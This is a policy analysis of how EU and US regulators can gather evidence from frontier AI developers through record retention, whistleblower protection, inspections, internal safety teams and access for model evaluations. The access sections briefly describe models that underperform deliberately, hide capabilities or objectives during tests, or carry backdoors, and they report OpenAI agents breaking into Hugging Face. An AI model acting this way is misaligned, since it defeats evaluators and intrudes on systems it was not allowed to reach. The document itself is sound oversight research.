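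A company with a large European business may also withhold answers, but the Commission has more leverage over it. Sorainen's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a case against the online marketplace Temu under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies. The Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information about its EU activities, IT systems and business records.

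### Making refusal less useful

The cheapest remedy is to make developers keep records before they have a reason to hide them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers must already maintain technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, so they can't use the excuse that a document doesn't exist. But the documentation is the developer's own account of its model, and the raw test logs behind it may be deleted in a routine clean-up. For AI systems, the AI Office can order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary. Articles 91 and 101 contain no such power for models, and adding one would cost developers little beyond storage.

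A regulator could also require developers to register a digital fingerprint of each important test record when they create it. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. It reveals nothing about the contents but would expose later edits. It would not expose a record that was false from the start or a test that the developer never registered.

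If records are still missing, the regulator can draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. Under a strong version in EU trade law, the Commission may decide on the "facts available" when a foreign exporter doesn't cooperate with an investigation into unfairly low prices, and the result may be worse for the exporter than if it had cooperated. Customs officers collect any extra duty at the border, so the Commission doesn't need access to the exporter's assets abroad.

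The AI rules let the Commission hold a developer's failure to cooperate against it only in narrow cases. If a company claims that documents are secret but doesn't justify the claim when asked, the Commission may treat them as not secret. It may also disregard a developer's reply to its preliminary findings if the reply arrives late. A broader rule, letting the regulator draw an inference from a missing record, would be most reasonable where the developer had a clear duty to keep the record. It would be unfair to a developer whose own government had forbidden it to hand the record over. An inference also wouldn't show what the model can do, so a regulator might win its case and still not know how dangerous the model is.

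Shareholders pay the company's fine, while the managers who chose to delay may lose nothing. Making managers personally liable addresses this weakness. Under Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who is responsible for its answer to an information request. That manager can be prosecuted for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the company complies. The AI Act has no equivalent for models, since Article 101 allows fines only on the developer. The Dutch authority announced that it was examining whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable. Directors who live abroad may be just as hard to reach as their company, though they may be easier to reach if they travel. Personal liability may also make managers more cautious about volunteering information, so it suits formal requests better than informal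 talks.

For companies outside the EU, the Act relies mainly on authorised representatives. Under Article 54, a foreign developer must appoint one in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market, unless the model is open-source and isn't in the most powerful class. The representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and give the AI Office information on request. A company can ignore the duty to appoint one too. The Italian authority ordered Clearview to appoint a representative under data protection law, but the order didn't make the authority's fines any easier to enforce.

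A representative can hand over only what it holds, and it does not have to pay the developer's fines. It must end its mandate if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, so the AI Office may lose its contact in the EU just as a case becomes serious. The representative must then immediately tell the Office why it left, which may be the Office's first warning.

The copy in the representative's files also gives some protection against a foreign government's export restrictions. These may stop a developer from sending new records to Brussels, but the government cannot easily recover documents that have been in the EU since the model's release. The required copy covers only technical documentation. If it also covered safety test results, the AI Office would have a fallback for the records that mattered most in the invented case. However, developers would reasonably worry about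 theft, and the representative, often a small firm, would need much better security.

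## Reaching the developer's staff and premises

A developer decides which documents to hand over, and its lawyers check them first. Its employees often know things the documents don't show, such as which test someone cut short before a launch. They can report a problem unprompted, answer a regulator's questions, or carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. In each role they help investigate their own employer, so the regulator has to protect them well enough that helping is worth the risk.

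### Reporting to the EU's AI Office

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies are among those who can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write anonymously in any EU language and attach documents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. A secure inbox lets them follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving a name, which is useful because a first tip rarely contains everything an investigator needs.

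Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) compares the tool with the Office's two other channels. Anyone can use a form to complain about an AI system, but they must identify themselves, and the form doesn't cover breaches of the rules on models. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain about the model's developer, but they must sign the form. Only insiders can report a breach of the model rules anonymously.

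A tip is most useful for drafting the next information request, because the Office can then ask for the results of a specific test run in a specific week. But if only four people knew about that test, the request may reveal the source. The Office could instead ask for the results of every test from that quarter and read the relevant ones first.

Documents from a whistleblower carry a further risk, because the developer's lawyers may see them. Under the European Commission's procedural rules, a developer that receives preliminary findings can ask to see the case file. A small group of its outside lawyers and experts normally gets the documents unredacted, on condition that they don't share them with the developer. The rules treat anyone who volunteered a document as having agreed to this. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold or redact a document when disclosure would harm whoever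 supplied it more than it would help the developer's defence. It is safer to use the leaked document to work out what to demand from the developer, and then put the developer's own copy in the file.

Legal protection against retaliation came after the Commission launched its whistleblower tool. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The directive works through member states' employment and civil law, but the developers of many leading models employ most of their engineers in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it against an American employer.

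### Protection in California and in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of these engineers. A developer of the largest models may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting, or use a contract to prevent a report, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53, for example by making a misleading statement about such risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

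Protected employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power over them or the power to fix the problem. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and pass reports to their directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

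That rule on proof may matter more than the ban on retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues who are considering a report can tell who is right.

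The main weakness of SB 53 is that its definition of a covered employee includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow wording to late amendments. An engineer on the training team who sees a colleague delete a test result would probably not be covered. California's general whistleblower statute would still protect the engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

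The law also doesn't protect reports to foreign regulators, including the AI Office. Neither does the federal immunity for people who reveal trade secrets to report a suspected crime, which covers disclosure only to lawyers and American officials. A San Francisco engineer who uses the EU tool therefore relies almost entirely on staying anonymous. As a partial remedy, the engineer could report in California and the attorney general could pass the substance to Brussels. The AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement.

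Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a security vulnerability or an "AI violation". An AI violation includes a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, so a report could qualify even if nobody had broken a safety rule. This would close a gap that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who feared risks that weren't yet illegal, complained about in a June 2024 open letter.

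The bill was still pending in November 2026. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, chairs the Judiciary Committee, but that committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows that the committee on health, education and labour has jurisdiction. Grassley tried to bypass the health committee in late September by seeking unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

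Federal law might also displace the protection that staff have now. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to the office of one of the lawmakers behind it (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The discussion draft of the Act included its own whistleblower protections (Mondaq, *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, 2026). Staff would be less protected if Congress replaced the state laws and dropped those protections during negotiations.

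### Whether staff know and trust the channels

Legal protection doesn't help staff who don't know about it or don't believe in it. The evidence on how staff see their protection is thin. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a campaign text by whistleblower advocates, draws on interviews with current and former staff of leading developers. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, and courts find that kind of retaliation hardest to recognise. The campaigners had an interest in finding problems, and they don't say what proportion of interviewees reported them.

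*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that AI workers in one study kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. People who are silent in front of colleagues may still write to a regulator in private, so the study is more useful for explaining why anonymity matters than for predicting how many tips to expect.

A better measure may come from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin. With Coventry University, it runs an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and has promised a report. The questions cover awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and the channels available. People who distrust reporting channels may also avoid surveys about them. Anonymity makes it hard to verify that respondents work where they say they do,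 so AIWI includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

Some reasons for distrust are visible from outside. In 2025, five of the six companies the campaign targeted had not published their whistleblowing policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also defend the company if a report led to a case. Google DeepMind had no public policy of its own as of November 2025, although Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) says Google's general code of conduct promises no retaliation. The Information reports that an unnamed company responded to AIWI's request for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

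Until 2024, OpenAI also required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI dropped the policy after press coverage. A regulator can't assume that staff who signed such agreements elsewhere know which clauses are void. It could publish a short, plain-language notice stating that no contract can stop someone from reporting to the regulator, and require developers to send it to everyone who joins or leaves.

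### Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, asked safety-minded employees of frontier AI companies to quit. His open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), argues that the companies' safety work does not slow a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their aim of releasing the next model. He wants these employees to work on safer designs elsewhere, including at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. He repeated the appeal in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026) in November, after Anthropic's stock market listing had made many of its employees rich.

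Bengio concedes that people inside have far more information than the public. For enforcement, this is the main cost of his proposal. Suppose that ten people know about a test result their company is hiding. Three of them care a great deal about safety, and each has a 30% chance of telling a regulator. The other seven each have a 3% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is

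1 − (0.7³ × 0.97⁷) = 0.72

If the three have already left, the chance falls to

1 − 0.97⁷ = 0.19

The numbers are invented, but the effect is large whenever a few people account for most of the willingness to report. Their replacements might be just as willing, though a company that has just lost its critics has some reason not to hire more.

Leaving also has benefits for enforcement, because a former employee has less to fear from a manager and can speak in public. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and openly criticised the company's culture, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear losing staff who decide they work for "the bad guys", and that this fear gives objectors influence. The threat of leaving may therefore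 be more useful than actually leaving, which ends the threat. Staying is not a reliable alternative either, as Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the week Robinson left.

Former staff's knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left in October can explain how a developer tested the model it released in September, but not the one it releases in March. A regulator should approach people soon after they leave, write down what they know, and ask which records would confirm it. It may want to hire some of them. For current cases it still needs people inside the developer, which Bengio's letter doesn't address. Whether someone does more good by leaving also depends on how much their work reduces risk, which varies by job.

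### Inspections and questions

A regulator that can't rely on people to volunteer information needs the power to enter offices and question staff. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, gave the AI Office the power to carry out inspections. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026.

The new Article 75a of the AI Act allows the AI Office to carry out "all necessary remote or on-site inspections", according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Office must first inform the authority of the member state where the company or its representative is based. During the inspection, it must tell the company the inspection's subject and purpose, the possible fines and the company's right to go to court. Where national law requires a judge's permission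 to enter, the Office must apply for it, and can do so in advance in case the company refuses entry. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's case file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the decision to inspect was lawful.

These powers do not cover general-purpose AI models as such. Article 75a lets the Office inspect for its tasks under one section of the Act, and those tasks concern only the AI systems it supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot. Models are supervised under a different section, which provides for information requests and evaluations but not inspections. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the Commission's authority over models still rests on Article 88.

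An inspector who enters a developer's office to examine its chatbot could still come across evidence about the model. Article 75a restricts the use of information from an inspection to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the rules on models are part of the same regulation. The Commission could therefore argue that it may use a test log found during the inspection in a case about the model. The developer would reply that the chatbot was a pretext, the same objection it could raise to a demand for chatbot records. The Commission's argument would be stronger if it could show that a real suspicion about the chatbot led it to the log.

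The power to question staff is weaker still, because Article 75a gives the Office no right to interview individuals. The Office can order a company to explain its AI systems, and can impose daily penalties to obtain correct and complete answers during an inspection. Both measures apply to the company, so an engineer who stays silent breaks no duty under the Act, although the company may have to pay. In competition cases, Commission inspectors can ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents and can record the answers.

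The EU's governments considered something closer to that approach. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes a draft that would have given inspectors access to the "premises, documents, employees and data" of AI companies. The final Article 75a doesn't give them the same access to employees. In a case about an AI model, the Office can neither enter the premises nor require an engineer to talk. It can demand a written explanation from the company, whose lawyers will probably write it, or invite the engineer to a voluntary interview.

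An inspection in Europe may also find little, because many developers keep their researchers and computers in the United States, where the EU has no power to send inspectors without American consent. But developers' European offices may have access to records stored abroad. In 2024 a judge at the EU's General Court refused to suspend an order that required the European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, to provide mailboxes kept in China. The company had argued that Chinese law barred it from complying. American export restrictions could create the same conflict for an AI developer.

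Companies may also resist once the inspectors are inside. In the mid-2010s, Uber repeatedly prevented investigators in several countries from seeing its data while they searched its offices. Bloomberg reported this in 2018, and leaked documents known as the Uber Files gave further detail in 2022. The investigators had a legal right to enter, but Uber still controlled the systems that held the evidence. Inspectors of AI companies face the same difficulty. The Office's retention orders and daily penalties would help, but they can't recover records that no longer exist.

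The simplest reform would be to extend inspections to cases about models and require named employees to answer factual questions. Employees should be able to bring a lawyer whom the company didn't choose, because a company lawyer represents the company. They should also be able to refuse questions if answering would incriminate them. Even a limited duty to answer helps witnesses who want to talk, since they can tell their managers that they had no choice.

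### Boeing employees as the regulator's delegates

American aviation is an example of a regulator relying on a company's employees to do the regulator's own work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before anyone can sell it, but lacks the staff to check every component, so it has long appointed some of the manufacturers' engineers to make findings on its behalf. Under the older system these engineers reported directly to the FAA. Since 2009 Boeing has run its own unit for this work, and Boeing managers choose and supervise its members. At the time of the 737 MAX the unit had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

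The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful during development, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's unit. A panel of experts from several aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in October 2019 that FAA staff had not known enough about how the software worked, partly because they received the information in fragments.

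The panel also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who worked for the FAA as delegates. The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegates who answered had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found cases in which delegates knew about a problem and didn't tell the FAA. In one case, a cockpit alert didn't work on most of the fleet, and the FAA learned of this only after the first crash.

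Individual dishonesty explains little of this. The delegates in effect worked for both the FAA and Boeing, but only Boeing decided their pay and promotion. Boeing also influenced the FAA's own managers, who the committee found had sometimes overruled FAA engineers after the company objected.

Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member of such a unit. Supervisors at makers of large airliners face a civil penalty if they interfere with a member's work for the FAA, and members must report interference. The FAA also assigns its own advisers to members, which restores some direct contact. It can't delegate the findings of critical safety assessments until it has itself checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

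An expert panel required by the same act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganised unit offered fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the ranking that decides who loses their job first. In 2019 the FAA took back the task of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, which it could do because it still employed inspectors who knew how. It let Boeing resume part of that work only in September 2025.

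### The internal safety teams of 2026

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027, so the teams are due to start before the standards are published. As in Boeing's unit, company employees will check the company's product, but the teams lack most of the protections Congress added after the crashes.

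| | Boeing's delegates after the reform | The internal AI safety teams |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal statute | Voluntary accord |
| Act on behalf of | The FAA | The company |
| Who approves members | The FAA | The company |
| Managers who interfere | Civil penalty | No penalty under the accord |
| If the team fails | The FAA can take the work back | No federal regulator to take over |

The January standards could improve some of these points, for example by requiring a team to report to the board rather than to the head of product. They can't make a team act for a regulator, because the United States has no federal AI regulator. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's latest dismissals show the danger of this approach. Koch founded AIWI and so has a stake in stronger outside protection, but the history of such teams supports the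 concern. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new team working on controlling very advanced AI a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both of the team's leaders had resigned.

Such safety teams can still be valuable to a regulator because they produce records and give it a named group of people who understand the risks. The EU's AI Office could ask a developer for its safety team's reports and any written objections to a release. A record showing that managers overruled the team's recommendation to delay would be much stronger evidence than a test score alone. Companies might then tell their teams to write less down. A duty to record each release decision, with the names of those who disagreed, would make that harder, but those people would need protection.

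A state that wants true delegates could borrow from the 2020 reform by approving the members, speaking to them without managers present and making interference punishable. It should also set their pay, or at least prevent the company from cutting it, because the 2024 panel still found that weakness at Boeing. Outside evaluators who work inside a developer avoid part of the problem because someone else employs them. Above all, the regulator should delegate only checks that it can do itself on a sample, or it won't be able to tell when the delegates have stopped being reliable.

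### The OpenAI staff letter

Staff may also side with their company as a group. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the following Monday, employees were signing a letter that demanded his return and the resignation of the whole board. They threatened to move to a new Microsoft unit under Altman, where they said Microsoft had assured them of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and most of its members left.

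The board had full legal authority over the company and still lost within five days. A regulator can reasonably infer that a developer's staff can organise very quickly, and that the power to give orders is weak if the people who must carry them out would rather leave. An order that threatened the company's survival could provoke a similar response. The regulator should therefore work out beforehand which employees it needs, how many people could do each job, and how it would manage if the employees it needs all resigned at once. Whether a state could compel engineers to keep working is a separate legal question, which matters most for stop orders.

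The letter is much weaker evidence that staff would defy the law. Signers were not asked to break the law, since employees are free to resign. Signing also carried little risk, because a rich company had offered to hire them all. If a regulator's rules apply to every developer in its market, engineers have less to gain by moving to a competitor, because they will face the same rules there. This would not help if the competitor could serve the same customers from outside the regulator's reach.

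It is also unclear from the number of signatures why people signed. Some admired Altman, and some feared that the company would collapse. A planned sale of employee shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was also at risk. Others may have signed because colleagues could see who hadn't. The board had given them little explanation, so they couldn't weigh its reasons against their own interests. A regulator that publishes its evidence might get a different response, but it would be unwise to count on one.

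The letter is also weak evidence of what individual employees would do in private. Seven months later, current and former OpenAI staff were among those who publicly asked for the right to warn about AI risks. An engineer may join colleagues in defending the company and still tell a regulator about a failed test, particularly if nobody will find out. A regulator facing an apparently united workforce should keep its anonymous channel open and offer individual interviews.

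## Getting into the model to test it

Documents and witnesses can show what a developer knew about its model, but not what the model can do if the developer never ran the right test. To find that out, the regulator has to run its own tests on the model, usually on the developer's computers, and its conclusions depend on how much access the developer allows.

### What each level of access shows

With ordinary access, the tester sends questions through an API and reads the answers, as a customer does. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on the public version may hide what the model could do. If the model declines to explain how to make a poison, for example, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer. They add that limits on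 the number of requests may leave too few answers for reliable statistics.

A dangerous answer is good evidence that a model is unsafe, whatever level of access the tester has, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a model answers dangerously once in every 10,000 questions of a certain kind. A tester who asks n such questions has a 0.9999ⁿ chance of never seeing a dangerous answer, which is 37% for 10,000 questions and 5% for 30,000. The chance of missing the danger is higher if the tester hasn't thought of the right kind of question.

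The developer can also give testers access to a version of the model without safeguards, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests and has no filters on questions or answers. Testing this version shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Some testers can read the model's written reasoning, which helps them tell whether it is unable to do a task or deliberately underperforming. Charnock and colleagues note that the results still depend on the tester's skill at drawing out the model's abilities, and that questioning alone is unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

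A model computes each word of its answer in a series of steps called layers. A tester with access to the model's internal activity can read the numbers at each layer, or change them and see how the answers change. The tester may also be able to train the model further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team limited to an API did not.

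A regulator that holds a copy of the weights can do all this on its own machines for as long as it likes, and the developer can't slow, watch or end the tests. But the regulator needs enough chips and skilled people to run the model, and it may lack the instructions, filters and tools that the developer adds for customers. These additions can change the model's performance considerably.

A regulator with access to the hosting infrastructure, the machines and software that serve customers, can check which version of the model people use and whether its filters are on. Otherwise, it has to trust the developer's claim that the model being tested is the one on sale.

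Testers also need time. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025. Charnock and colleagues find that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model generally. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs before it released models of this class widely. Meanwhile, it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations to find and repair flaws in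 important software.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model that month. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. In three of ten attempts, the model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed, in three of ten attempts (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). By then, a regulator relying on the April results would have underestimated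 the model.

The European Commission had no access at all. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May. It is unclear how firmly the Commission asked for access. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question when a journalist asked whether it had requested access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

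That same week, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its own model for security work. The Commission welcomed the offer before deciding which of its bodies would use the model. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look more helpful than its rival, so the offer did not guarantee access to its next model. Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would ensure it had access to Mythos if needed (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

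Anthropic publicly attributed the limited release to the risk of misuse. It said it missed a European Parliament hearing on Mythos in early May because the invitation came at short notice. Neither reason explains why the Commission had to wait when the British institute did not. The Star's *EU girds for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the talks who expected any access for the EU to need the US government's approval. The White House had recently rejected Anthropic's plan to give the model to several dozen more organisations. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested another explanation to Schaefer, which may also be true. He said Anthropic might simply want the best testers and the fewest leaks, since the British institute had a proven record and the AI Office did not.

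In late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. The talks then turned to how ENISA would keep the model secure (Pisonero Hernández, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The talks also had to settle how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's systems while ENISA used the model (Financial Times, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*). The US export order of June interrupted the talks, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to access (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

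ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 10 September. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of the agency's access, which did not include the newer Mythos 5.1. By then, OpenAI had given ENISA access to GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026).

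### Access for defence and access for enforcement

ENISA's access helps Europe defend its software, but it doesn't help the AI Office check whether Anthropic is complying with the AI Act. A defender uses the model to find as many flaws as possible in its own systems. An enforcer tests the model itself, with and without safeguards, compares the results with what the developer reported, and may use them against the developer. ENISA negotiated its access and could lose it, whereas the AI Office can demand access under threat of a fine.

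Access to models for cyber defence is easy to confuse with access for enforcement, partly because the same officials deal with both. In July the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that the EU's action plan on cybersecurity offered a blueprint for organising access to models and choosing "trusted users" (White, *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*). If the AI Office relied on that defensive plan for enforcement, a developer could cite ENISA's access as proof of cooperation, or quietly let it lapse when a case began. Separate agreements would make such pressure harder to apply.

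Defensive access can still help an enforcement case. If ENISA found that a model could attack a power grid, the AI Office would have a good reason to open its own evaluation. It could then repeat the test under its own powers, so the evidence wouldn't depend on an agreement with the developer.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office may evaluate a model on two grounds, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can check whether the developer complies with the Act if the answers to its information requests are insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most powerful models, without requesting information first, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. In both cases the Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

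Commissioner Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that developers' incident reports did not give the Commission an overall picture and that it had learned of some incidents from the press. She said information requests always came first but investigations could follow. If OpenAI and Anthropic leave the same gaps in their answers to the November questions, the Office will have the first ground for testing their models.

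The European Commission then adopts a decision requesting access. The decision must give reasons and a deadline, and refusal carries the same maximum fine as ignoring an information request. Article 2 of the procedural rules the Commission adopted in July 2026 sets out what the decision can require, and each requirement addresses a way access can fail.

| What the decision can require | The failure it answers |
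|---|---|
| Named tools, components and conditions, with a deadline | Months of talks over type and scope, as with ENISA |
| Minimum speed and throughput | Slow accounts that leave tests unfinished |
| Every level of access that employees have | Outsiders see less than staff do |
| The weights | The developer slows, changes or ends the service during testing |
| The hosting infrastructure | The developer opens a different version from the one on sale |
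| Inspecting and changing the model's state as it runs | The model behaves well in tests and hides what it can do |
| No logs of the Commission's tests | The developer learns the questions and prepares for them |
| No constraints that materially impede the evaluation | Obstacles that nobody foresaw, such as filters or contract terms |

The throughput clause can decide whether a test is possible. The British institute gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) for each of ten attempts at its simulated attack, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. Processing the full billion tokens would take about two weeks on an account limited to 50,000 tokens a minute, but a little over eight hours at 2 million a minute.

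METR's August 2026 investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed the need for staff-level access. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI gave three researchers six days at its offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR's was the only outside investigation of the incident. Under Article 2, the Commission could have asked for the model itself and whatever access OpenAI's own investigators had.

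The clause on logs makes it harder for a developer to recognise the regulator's account from its questions and give it a more cautious model. Volkswagen admitted to a similar deception in 2015, when its diesel cars were found to contain software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test ran. But logs also help the developer notice a thief using the regulator's account, which may be why the Commission can have them switched off only as far as the evaluation needs. The regulator could keep its own log and open it to the developer if either suspects a theft. It also needs access to the hosting infrastructure to check that the developer's logging is off, since the developer's staff control the switch.

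Article 2 leaves developers some room to resist. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a developer could accept tests through an API and argue in court that the Commission doesn't need the weights. The Commission can best protect itself by explaining in its decision why it needs each kind of access it demands. A developer might also argue that the Act doesn't cover a model offered only to selected partners. The Act covers models on the EU market, and in May Sioli discussed Anthropic's commitments under the code of practice in terms of a general release. This gap matters because developers may keep their most dangerous models in limited release the longest.

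As of late November, when Uuk summarised the open letter calling for evaluations, the Commission had not publicly used these powers. Its first access decision will test the wording of Article 2, so it would be sensible to start with a model that is clearly on sale in Europe.

### Trading access for data and computing power

A regulator that can't get deep access to a model may be able to make up for it by asking more questions or using more computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested how far this works by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied each probe's access, the number of questions and answers it learned from, and its size, which stood for the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times and looked for different mixes that gave equally good audits.

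The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, using 1,650 small models the researchers had trained for this purpose. Asking more questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large, and using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap in treatment is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it by collecting enough answers.

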